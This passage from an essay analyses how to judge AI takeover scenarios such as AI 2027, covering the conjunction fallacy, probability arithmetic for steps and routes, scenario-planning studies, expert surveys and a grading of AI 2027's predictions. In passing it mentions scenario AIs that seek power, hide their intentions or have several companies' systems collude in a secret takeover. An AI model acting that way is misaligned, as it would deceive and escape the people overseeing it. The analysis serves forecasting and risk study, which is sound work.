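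The students may have taken "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who wasn't a feminist, so the researchers changed the wording for another group to "a bank teller whether or not she is active in the feminist movement". In that group of 75 students, 57% still rated the feminist bank teller as more likely. When 60 students chose between two bets instead, 56% picked the one that could win only if the other also won. Training helped, but 36% of 64 graduate students who had taken several statistics courses still made the error.

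Professional forecasters have also rated a combination of events as more likely than one of those events alone. In July 1982, 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts, estimated the probability of various events happening in 1983. One group gave a complete suspension of diplomatic relations between the United States and the Soviet Union an average probability of 0.14%. The other group gave a Russian invasion of Poland together with a suspension of relations 0.47%, more than three times as much. Each person saw only one version, so nobody could have read the shorter one as ruling out an invasion.

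The invasion made the diplomatic break easier to believe because it supplied a cause. Tversky and Kahneman think that people asked about a cause and an effect together tend to answer an easier question: how likely the effect would be if the cause had already happened. They tested whether the causal link matters by asking about heart attacks. Of 115 students, 58% thought that a man picked at random was more likely to be over 55 and have had a heart attack than simply to have had a heart attack. When the age and the heart attack belonged to two unrelated men, the error rate fell to 29%.

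Takeover scenarios consist largely of such links. *AI 2027* explains why its AI system wants power, why its developers miss the warning signs and why they keep using it. A reader who doubts that AI could take over may find this story convincing, even though the bare claim must be at least as probable as any one account of how it would happen. In the essay *Conjunction Fallacy*, Eliezer Yudkowsky draws the same lesson from the Istanbul experiment and invites readers to count the details in their favourite futurist's predictions. The argument he makes with Nate Soares is less open to this criticism because they decline to predict how or when AI would defeat humanity.

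Tversky and Kahneman chose problems that would provoke this error, so their experiments don't show how often people make it in everyday life. They also found that students made it less often when asked about numbers of people instead of percentages. When they asked what percentage of men had had heart attacks, and what percentage both had had heart attacks and were over 55, 65% of 147 students gave the narrower group the higher figure. When they asked about numbers of men out of 100, 25% of 117 students did so. The rate fell to 11% of 360 students when they also asked how many of the 100 men were over 55.

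Scenario writers could borrow this method by asking readers to picture 100 futures that begin today. They could then ask how many include an AI takeover, and in how many of those China steals a model before the takeover. Few people would give a larger number for the second question.

Detail is still useful. As Tversky and Kahneman point out, a forecast of 6% to 9% inflation can be more valuable than one of 3% to 12%, although the wider range is more likely to be right. Officials can't do much to prepare for "something goes wrong with AI", but they can prepare for a stolen model, provided they remember that theft is only one way things could go wrong.

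### Steps and routes

Critics of takeover scenarios often count the steps. If a takeover needs ten things to happen and each has an 80% chance, the whole chain has a probability of about 11%:

0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.11

Defenders often count the routes instead. If AI could take over in five independent ways and each has a 10% chance, the probability of at least one takeover is about 41%:

1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.41

Both calculations are correct. The first gives the chance of one story, and the second gives the chance of an outcome that several stories could produce. Both results can be true at once, because a ten-step chain is roughly as probable as one of the defender's routes, and five independent chains of that length would give a 43% chance of at least one takeover. A critic who shows that one story is improbable has therefore shown little about takeover in general unless there are few other routes, while a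 defender who lists many routes still has to show that each is as likely as he assumes.

Independence is a strong assumption in both cases, and real steps and routes usually have causes in common. Suppose there is an even chance that AI research speeds up sharply. If it does, each of the ten steps has a 95% chance. If it doesn't, each has a 65% chance. The average for each step is still 80%, but the chance of the whole chain rises to 31%:

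(0.95¹⁰ + 0.65¹⁰) ÷ 2 ≈ 0.31

A shared cause has the opposite effect on routes. Suppose all five require AI systems that seek power, and the chance of developers building such systems is 20%. If they do, each route has a 50% chance of success, so its overall probability is still 10%. But the chance that at least one route succeeds falls from 41% to 19%:

0.2 × (1 − 0.5⁵) ≈ 0.19

| How the events are related | Ten steps at 80% each, all needed | Five routes at 10% each, any one enough |
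|---|---|---|
| Independent | 11% | 41% |
| Partly dependent on a shared cause, as in the examples | 31% | 19% |
| All happen or none do | 80% | 10% |
| As incompatible as possible | 0% | 50% |

Assuming independence therefore usually favors whoever is doing the calculation, because it makes the critic's chain look less likely than it is and the defender's list of routes look more dangerous. The exception is when one event makes another less likely. For instance, an AI system that gathers resources quickly may be more likely to alarm people into stopping it, so a chain that needs both speed and secrecy could have less than an 11% chance.

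Multiplication needs no assumption of independence if each estimate takes the earlier steps as given:

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B, given A)

Someone estimating how likely a company is to catch a deceptive AI system has to imagine a company in which AI already does most of the research. This is hard to do, and they may slip back into thinking about today's companies.

The number of steps also depends partly on how the analyst presents the argument. An analyst can split an 80% step into two steps of about 89% each without changing the overall probability. But if a critic splits the step and gives each half 80%, the combined probability of the two halves falls to 64%, even though the critic has learned nothing new about AI.

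Koçak and colleagues provide a rough check on whether pessimists rely on longer arguments. In the 1,943 conclusions they extracted from Lex Fridman's podcast, pessimistic ones rested on an average of 5.85 premises and optimistic ones on 5.47. If every premise were necessary, independent and 80% likely, this difference would lower the chance of being right only from 30% for the typical optimistic conclusion to 27% for the typical pessimistic one.

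How the premises fit together matters more than how many there are. Yann LeCun uses three parallel lines of argument to conclude that catastrophic risks are manageable, while Roman Yampolskiy's case that nobody can control superintelligence permanently is a single nested argument. This reverses the usual pattern for optimists and pessimists. About three quarters of all the conclusions also depended on at least one premise that the speaker never stated, so counting only the stated premises makes most arguments look shorter than they are.

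People also find some outcomes easier to imagine than others. Tversky and Kahneman warn that scenarios favour an outcome reached through a series of likely steps, such as the success of a careful plan, over an equally probable outcome that could come about in many unlikely ways, such as the plan's failure. This bias could make readers overestimate the chance that an AI system takes over by carrying out a plan step by step. It could equally make them overestimate the chance that a government's plan to control AI succeeds, because dozens of small mishaps could each ruin the plan and none would make a compelling story.

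Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) raise a broader objection after reviewing 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI. They find many bold claims with little support, including speculative calculations of catastrophic tipping points. They also cite the philosopher Alfred Nordmann's complaint about "if and then" reasoning about technology, in which a writer introduces something as a possibility and then treats it as a fact a few pages later. This matters when multiplying probabilities, because forgetting an "if" means treating a step that is, for example, 80% likely as certain.

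However, the review searched only two academic databases, in September 2024, so its evidence excludes *AI 2027* and most of the other scenarios that governments and AI companies now discuss. Bareis and colleagues make a good case for distrusting precise numbers in this literature, but a poorly supported probability may be too low as easily as too high, so their case is not evidence that the risk is small.

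### What scenario exercises do to judgment

The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who spent two decades testing political experts' predictions, had experts imagine many different futures for Canada, including its break-up, and for the Japanese economy. Before the exercise, the probabilities they gave to the possible outcomes added up to about 100%, as they should. Afterwards, the average expert's probabilities for Canada added up to 158% (summarised by Bryan Caplan, Econlib, 2006).

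The experts had become more open-minded but less accurate, because they raised their probabilities for events that never happened. Tetlock divides experts into "hedgehogs", who interpret events through one big theory, and "foxes", who draw on many ideas and usually predict better. In this exercise, the foxes who specialised in the subject made the largest errors. They could easily imagine Quebec leaving, the Atlantic provinces staying with Ontario and Alberta turning towards the United States, and picturing each possibility made it seem more likely to them. Hedgehogs avoided this mistake because they dismissed such stories.

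Dividing every figure by 1.58 would bring the total back to 100% and turn a 40% estimate into about 25%. But this would correct the experts' judgment only if the exercise had inflated every outcome equally, and it probably inflated vivid outcomes more than dull ones. In a set of AI scenarios, a robot uprising might need a much larger correction than a future in which companies slowly learn to use chatbots.

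There is little evidence that scenarios reduce overconfidence, though consultants often recommend them for that purpose. Phadnis et al. (2017) searched the literature and found only three earlier experiments on whether scenario planning changes managers' judgment, all with students. Two measured confidence and got opposite results. The third found that scenario planning reduced framing bias, the tendency to choose differently when only the wording of the options changes.

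Phadnis et al. then tested experts in the field. The experts changed their view of a long-term investment according to how it would fare in the scenario they had used, and those who worked with several scenarios came to prefer more flexible options. This suggests that using several scenarios can help officials who want robust policies, and that officials given only one will tend to judge policies by how they fare in it.

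Paul Schoemaker conducted one of the two conflicting experiments on confidence. In 1993 he reported two tests of how scenarios affect the ranges people give for uncertain quantities and two tests of whether their beliefs are consistent. He concluded that scenarios help by setting one bias against another. People usually give ranges that are too narrow, but a vivid story makes a neglected possibility seem more likely than it is, which can lead them to widen the range.

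This also explains how scenarios could help in one study and do harm in Tetlock's. Suppose an official is sure that human-level AI will arrive between 2040 and 2050. A story set in 2028 might lead the official to widen the range to 2028–2050, which would improve the forecast if the original range was too narrow but worsen it if the range was already about right. Scenarios are therefore most useful to people who have considered only one future, and riskier for specialists who already spend most of their time thinking about possible futures.

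Training may reduce the harm. Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Developing expert political judgment*, tested a short course against bias in a four-year series of forecasting tournaments for the US intelligence community. The course lasted less than an hour and made forecasts 6% to 11% more accurate than a control group's. According to Collins, in *Better forecasting*, some participants instead learned to develop scenarios. Their instructions included the rule that Tetlock's experts broke, that the probabilities of all the options must add up to 100%. The accuracy figures come from the course against bias, so they show that small reminders can help, but not that scenarios improve forecasts.

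### Should scenarios carry probabilities?

The British government and others publish AI scenarios without probabilities, partly to stop officials from planning only for the most likely one. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations' expert body on the subject, made the same choice in 2000, when it published 40 scenarios of future emissions without saying how likely any of them was. Climate researchers have argued about that choice ever since. Like the British AI scenarios, the emissions scenarios left out new policies that might solve the problem.

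Stephen Schneider, a climatologist, objected in *Nature* in 2001 that if scientists withheld probabilities, decision-makers would supply their own with less knowledge. Arnulf Grübler and Nebojša Nakićenović, who had helped to write the scenarios, replied that probabilities in natural science rest on repeated measurements. Future emissions cannot be measured this way because they depend on choices that people have yet to make and will happen only once.

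Later events supported Schneider's worry. About a decade later, climate researchers developed a new set of emissions pathways. Many studies and news reports called the highest, RCP8.5, "business as usual", as though it were what would happen without further action. Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters argued in *Nature* in 2020 that this was misleading, because the pathway required coal use to grow about fivefold by the end of the century. Other researchers defended RCP8.5 that year by pointing out that total emissions since 2005 had followed it closely. Both observations could be true, since a pathway that matches emissions for fifteen years can still be a poor guide to the rest of the century.

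An official who sees five AI scenarios side by side may give each a 20% chance without noticing, or treat the most dramatic one as the default. Leaving probabilities out of the scenarios hides these guesses but doesn't prevent them.

The exact sequence of events in any detailed scenario has almost no chance of happening, so a probability makes sense only for a broad class of futures. An example of such a class is "AI research is fully automated by 2030 and no government controls the result", which is much broader than a story with named companies and a 6–4 committee vote. The classes should not overlap, and one should cover every future the others leave out, so that the probabilities add up to 100%.

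Axios' *A new science of prediction* (2020) cites political scientists who wanted to combine forecasts and scenarios because the two have opposite weaknesses. A forecast can be exact about one small event without making clear what it means, while a scenario is clearly meaningful but doesn't indicate how seriously to take it. Analysts could use scenarios to decide which questions matter, then have forecasters estimate the probabilities of early events that would distinguish one scenario from another.

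Sarma and colleagues recommend going further and asking conditional questions. A minister who is told that an event has a 20% chance of happening still doesn't know whether any policy would change that. It would be more useful to estimate the chance with and without a treaty, as the *AI 2040* group did for its several plans. Conditional forecasts also answer part of Grübler and Nakićenović's objection, because they don't require anyone to predict what governments will choose.

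### How experts weigh AI scenarios

In a 2021 survey, Sam Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett asked researchers to assume that AI had already caused an existential catastrophe and to say how it happened. About 75 responded, and they gave similar weight to the three best-known takeover scenarios.

People easily misread such results. The average of 16% for a sudden takeover by a superintelligence was a share of the total risk of catastrophe, so for someone who put that risk at 10%, it would mean a 1.6% chance of that scenario. The design had an advantage over Tetlock's exercise, because it included a category for other causes and so gave respondents no reason to let the total exceed 100%. The answers are now mainly of historical interest, because the researchers gave them before ChatGPT existed and few could have had today's AI agents in mind.

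The Forecasting Research Institute, which Tetlock helped to found, regularly surveys a panel of several hundred experts about AI. In results published in November 2025, the panel members estimated which of three descriptions of AI in 2030 would be closest to reality. In the slow version, AI is a useful assistant but doesn't transform much. In the rapid version, it outperforms any human software engineer and compresses years of research into days or weeks. The average expert gave the slow version a 28% chance and the rapid version 23%, which left about half for the version in between.

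Asking which description will be closest solves the problem of detail. Every possible future is closest to one of the three, so the probabilities can add up to 100% even if no description comes true exactly. The figures predate the hundreds of mathematical results that AI systems produced in 2026, so they probably understate the chance of rapid progress in research. They also concern only what AI can do, so a world could match the rapid description with people still firmly in control.

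People disagree far more about whether humans would lose control or die out. For the study *Belief Updating in AI-Risk Debates*, Josh Rosenberg, Ezra Karger and colleagues at the institute brought together 22 people with opposing views. The concerned participants, all specialists in the subject, put the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%. The sceptics, mostly people with excellent forecasting records, put it at 0.12%. As in the earlier tournament on extinction risk, long discussions barely narrowed the disagreement.

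The participants also looked for events before 2030 that ought to change their minds. One of the best they found would be expected to narrow the 20-point gap by only about one percentage point. Even well-chosen evidence might therefore leave both sides roughly where they started, which helps explain why a year of dramatic AI news can fail to settle the argument.

The two groups came much closer when the question was broader. The sceptics gave a median probability of 30%, and the concerned group 40%, that AI would cause extinction, a large fall in population or very low well-being within the next thousand years. The sceptics' figure was 250 times their estimate for a catastrophe by 2100. Some of that increase reflects the longer period and wider range of harms, as the conjunction rule requires. But people who thought AI was harmless would not have given 30%. Much of the disagreement between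 the groups was about whether disaster would come this century and in its most extreme form, so a sceptic about rapid takeover may still have good reason to worry about a gradual one.

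## How published AI scenarios compare with events

Most AI scenarios are hard to check because they contain few dates or figures. *AI 2027* is an exception, and Lifland and Kokotajlo, who co-wrote it, have compared it with events. In February, their *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that measurable progress in 2025 was about 65% as fast as predicted. In July, with more data, they raised this to about 75%.

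### How the authors graded AI 2027

Each prediction was given a multiplier that compares the pace of real events with the pace in the scenario. A multiplier of 1 means that events moved as fast as predicted. At 0.5 they moved half as fast, so something predicted to take six months would take twelve.

*AI 2027* places the takeoff from fully automated coding to superintelligence in 2027, about 21 to 33 months after publication. At 65% of the scenario's pace, the takeoff would start after about 32 months (21 ÷ 0.65) and end after about 51 (33 ÷ 0.65), between late 2027 and mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo also expected growth in training compute and staff to slow, so they put the takeoff between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

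The 65% figure depends on the averaging method. Seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, where progress mostly kept pace with the predictions. Counting all 15 equally gives an average of 75%, but averaging within each category first gives computing less weight and produces a figure between 58% and 66%. For example, suppose the seven computing predictions had a multiplier of 1, meaning progress matched the predicted pace, and the other eight, spread evenly over four categories, had 0.5. The average by prediction would be 0.73 ((7 × 1 + 8 × 0.5) ÷ 15), and the average by category would be 0.6 ((1 + 4 × 0.5) ÷ 5).

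The authors prefer the category average because they are less uncertain about how much computing power companies will have than about what AI will be able to do with it. An earlier forecast supports that choice. A reader of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* quoted Scott Alexander's review of a model by Ajeya Cotra, which was close on spending and the price of computing but assumed that algorithms would improve by 30% a year, when the actual figure was about 200%.

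| Subject | *AI 2027* | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, in mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue in late 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company reaches a valuation of $500 billion | June 2025 | By October 2025 |
| Leading company's lead over its American rivals in late 2025 | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |
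| China combines its AI projects | Mid-2026 | No sign of it by August 2026 |

Lifland and Kokotajlo graded their own work, chose what to count and had to guess some outcomes, such as the size of the largest training runs. When the AI Futures Project graded the scenario again in August 2026, it put the pace at 70% to 90%, depending on the metrics and the averaging method. By then it had dropped some older predictions, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores, which may explain part of the improvement. But the group published its estimates in a spreadsheet and admitted clear misses. Its largest error was about how prominent AI would become in public opinion.

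Outsiders also found the scenario's dates somewhat early. *Agents lag behind AI 2027′s schedule* (2025) judged that AI agents were behind after three and a half months. *Checking in on AI-2027* found that an agent beat the computer-use score the scenario predicted for August 2025, but only in October.

AI 2027 was meant to be a fast scenario, so a modest lag behind it is less of a failure than it sounds. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander suggested treating it as an 80th-percentile case for speed, meaning about four in five futures would be slower.

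### Behind on one measure, ahead on another

In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues estimated that AI's effect on its own development was five months ahead of the scenario, which seemed to reverse the earlier assessment. The probability of this outcome had been less than 4% even in their most aggressive model.

*AI 2027* had looked worst on this measure in February, when its authors put the growth in AI's contribution to research at 17% of the predicted pace. Most of that shortfall arose because they had revised their estimate of the starting point. Suppose they had believed in April 2025 that AI was speeding up research by 10%, and had predicted that the speedup would reach 20% by the end of the year. They later decide that the true figures were 2% and 12%. The gain of ten percentage points matches the prediction, but measured from the original 10% it looks like a gain of only two.

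A scenario can therefore be behind events on one measure and ahead of them on another. Benchmark scores measure what models can do, while the November figure concerns how much they help researchers, and the two need not rise together. Progress can also start slowly and then accelerate more sharply than in the scenario, which an average over 2025 would not show.

The lead is less certain than the lag because the November figure comes from one company's partly secret data, while benchmark scores are public. If AI's contribution were at the low end of METR's range, a speed-up of about 1.24 times instead of 1.7, the five-month lead would shrink or disappear.

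*I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives another reason for doubt. To explain most of the acceleration, AI would have to make each researcher about seven times as fast. By Tadepalli's calculation, Anthropic would then rather lose 98% of its researchers than its best AI models. When OpenAI asked its own researchers about a similar trade, the median answer was to give up 40% of their colleagues, which implies a speedup of about 1.3 times. OpenAI's question compared its best models with the older GPT-5.2 instead of with no AI, so the full speedup is probably larger, but it could be much larger and still be well below seven. Tadepalli also points out that Google DeepMind has caught up with its rivals' public models, which would be surprising if having better internal AI already determined which company was ahead.

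### The dispute over the timeline model

*AI 2027* came with a statistical model of when AI would become superhuman at coding. In June 2025, a computational physicist who blogs as titotal criticized the model in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*. The critique focused mainly on superexponential growth, in which each doubling of the length of tasks AI can complete takes less time than the last. Lifland had given such growth a 45% chance even without AI helping with the research.

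On such a curve, if the first doubling takes five months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, infinitely many doublings take only 50 months (5 ÷ 0.1). The curve reaches infinity on the same date whether AI can now do one-minute or one-hour tasks, so the forecast hardly depends on how capable AI is today. titotal objected that there was very little evidence for this shape and that the choice of curve was arbitrary, and also found a mistake in a graph the authors had circulated, which did not represent their model's typical results.

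Lifland replied for himself and Kokotajlo, accepting the mistake in the graph and some smaller ones. They gave titotal a $500 reward. He defended the idea of superexponential growth by arguing that an AI able to do a 100-year project would probably need little extra skill for a 1,000-year one, whereas going from one day to ten might be hard. Even without such growth, he said, the model would give superhuman coders more than a 10% chance of arriving by the end of 2027. He also thought the model was the best available, despite its faults. *The practical value of flawed models* takes a middle position, praising titotal's work but defending the use of imperfect models. Its author had already set the chance of superexponential growth to about zero.

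The faulty graph later affected the scenario's grade. The length of coding tasks that AI can complete grew 1.04 times as fast as in a central run of the model, in which superhuman coders arrive in March 2027, but only 0.66 times as fast as the curve on the graph. Readers who remember the graph will therefore think the forecast was too fast, although its authors consider it accurate.

Personal judgment still affects the group's forecasts a great deal. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) forecast when a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for the work. Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him and he cut the length of task AI would need to manage from three years to one. That removes about 1.6 doublings of task length, which brings the date forward by about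 six months at his estimate of four months per doubling.

In August 2026 Lifland conceded that the original model's forecast had probably been too early. It had predicted superhuman coders in December 2028, while his own median was 2030, which he now thought looked closer to the truth. Three months later he and his colleagues expected a superhuman AI *researcher* in 2027. titotal was right about the model's weaknesses, but those weaknesses didn't show that its date was wrong.

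### "What 2026 looks like"

Much of the trust in *AI 2027* comes from an earlier scenario, "What 2026 looks like", which Kokotajlo published in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. It describes, year by year, companies competing to turn large language models into products and AI assistants eventually becoming common. The broad outline was right, but some details were wrong. He expected AI to match experts at the negotiation game Diplomacy in 2025, but Meta's Cicero was already playing at about the level of strong human players in 2022. He has also acknowledged that AI propaganda has been less effective than he feared.

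This is an impressive record for one person and one story. It is weaker evidence about scenario writing in general, since people remember the 2021 scenario that came close and have forgotten the others. Kokotajlo considered *AI 2027* more speculative than the 2021 story, which mostly continued existing trends. *AI 2027* continues them for only about two years before its intelligence explosion begins. He said it would be a huge achievement if *AI 2027* looked as accurate in 2029 as the earlier story did in 2025.

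### Who expected too little

Most other forecasters did worse because they were too cautious. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the writer Benjamin Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of AI progress. The general public and people with excellent records in forecasting geopolitics underestimated progress the most. AI experts came closer but still underestimated it, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd suggests that when company leaders promised something in six months, people should have expected it in six to eighteen.

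| Forecast | Expected | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Todd: score on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics benchmark | 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Todd: score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark | 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Most forecasters: length of task AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| AI researchers surveyed in 2024: AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | About 2054 | 2026 |
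| *AI 2027*: leading AI company's annualised revenue | $38 billion in September 2026 | About $65 billion |

Todd attributes his errors to two causes. In early 2025 he wasn't sure whether the faster progress of the previous year would last, so he often chose a figure halfway between the fast and slow trends. He also misread benchmark scores. A rise from 2% to 4% looks trivial, but it is a doubling, and the next steps on the same curve are 8% and 16%.

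Forecasters overestimated some results and underestimated others. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses a survey whose respondents expected a top score of 88% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of 2025, but the best score was 81%. The same respondents underestimated AI companies' combined revenue by about half. Todd and most other forecasters correctly predicted that AI would have little effect on overall output and employment by now, which fits Narayanan and Kapoor's view that AI spreads slowly. Todd's essay is a less reliable guide to who forecast best, because it covers only 18 months, during which AI did unusually well. Cautious forecasters would look better if progress slowed in 2027.

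### How the government scenarios have aged

The British and OECD scenarios have no probabilities attached, so they can't be wrong in the way Todd's forecasts were, but they can still go out of date. The 2023 British set was replaced in less than three years. The new set drops the scenario in which AI disappoints and allows for a takeoff.

The OECD's scenarios became outdated faster. They appeared in February 2026 but used evidence only up to October 2025. The best FrontierMath score more than doubled between the end of 2025 and September 2026, so progress did not stall at the October 2025 level. The scenario in which progress slows is still possible because it describes 2030, but the slowdown would have to start from a much higher level than the OECD's experts had seen.

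A shortage of chips or money could still stop progress in 2027, but testing a policy only against the old "stall" scenario would mean relying on outdated conditions.

### Why early success says little about takeover

None of these scores covers the events that make the scenarios frightening. For example, *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* grades a 2024 essay series by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who predicted AGI by 2027, then an intelligence explosion, and then superintelligence that gives its owners a decisive advantage. In June 2026 the scorecard listed the first prediction as open and the other two as pending.

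Getting the early steps right would matter more if only people who expect a takeover had predicted them. But the *AI 2027* team and Narayanan and Kapoor agreed that AI would remain a normal technology until strong AGI arrived. Suppose someone puts the chance of a takeover at 10%. If the events of 2025 and 2026 were 60% likely in worlds heading for a takeover and 50% likely in all others, seeing them should raise the estimate only to about 12%:

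(0.1 × 0.6) ÷ (0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.5) ≈ 0.12

Tadepalli makes a similar point about the November forecasts. People who expect superintelligence to take much longer usually think the delay will come after AI has automated AI research, for example because AI needs data from other fields. METR's report gives them no reason to change their minds about that.

Claims about AI's goals are even harder to grade. One reader of the February grading said that researchers can check predictions about benchmarks and revenue, but can't tell whether a model is aligned until something goes wrong. If an AI system in 2026 had been hiding its intentions as Agent-4 does, the grades would have been the same. Nobody can test predictions of lock-in this way, because a few years of events can't show that a regime will last for centuries.

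Some of the wrong predictions may matter more than the average pace. *AI 2027* gave its leading company a comfortable lead over other American companies, but the real race has been much closer. A closer race leaves less time to stop and fix a dangerous model. It also means a secret takeover would succeed only if several companies' systems cooperated or stayed silent.

### When scenarios change what happens

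Unlike weather forecasts, AI scenarios can affect what they predict, because people who read about an AI race may join it, try to stop it or invest in it. JD Vance, the US vice-president and one of the few people who could slow such a race, told *The New York Times* in May 2025 that he had read *AI 2027*, a scenario about the dangers of racing. When the interviewer asked whether the United States could pause AI development if it became dangerous, Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause as well. In September 2026 the AI Futures Project also gave evidence to a US Senate subcommittee.

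Older warnings about AI may have helped start the race to build AGI. In 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that Yudkowsky had done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else. He credited Yudkowsky with getting many people interested in AGI, helping DeepMind get funding and influencing the decision to found OpenAI. Altman may have been biased because Yudkowsky is a critic, but he knew firsthand how OpenAI was founded.

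After publishing *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner started an investment fund of the same name to bet on the future it described, and by 2025 the fund managed more than $1.5 billion. Money invested in chips and power stations makes the predicted build-out a little more likely, but the fund's effect is probably small compared with that of the hundreds of billions of dollars that large technology companies spend each year.

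Individuals respond to scenarios as well. titotal's strongest complaint about *AI 2027* was that people were basing major life decisions on its model. These cases show that scenarios reach and persuade people, but none shows that a scenario changed how fast AI developed. Vance might have worried about China anyway, and investors had many other reasons to buy chip companies.

If *AI 2027* helped persuade governments to slow AI down and no takeover followed, critics could say the danger had never existed. Partly to avoid confusion about this, the AI Futures Project announced in August 2026 that its forecasts now assume development goes as fast as is technically feasible. A deliberate slowdown would therefore not count against the forecasts, but it would also prevent anyone from finding out whether they had been right.
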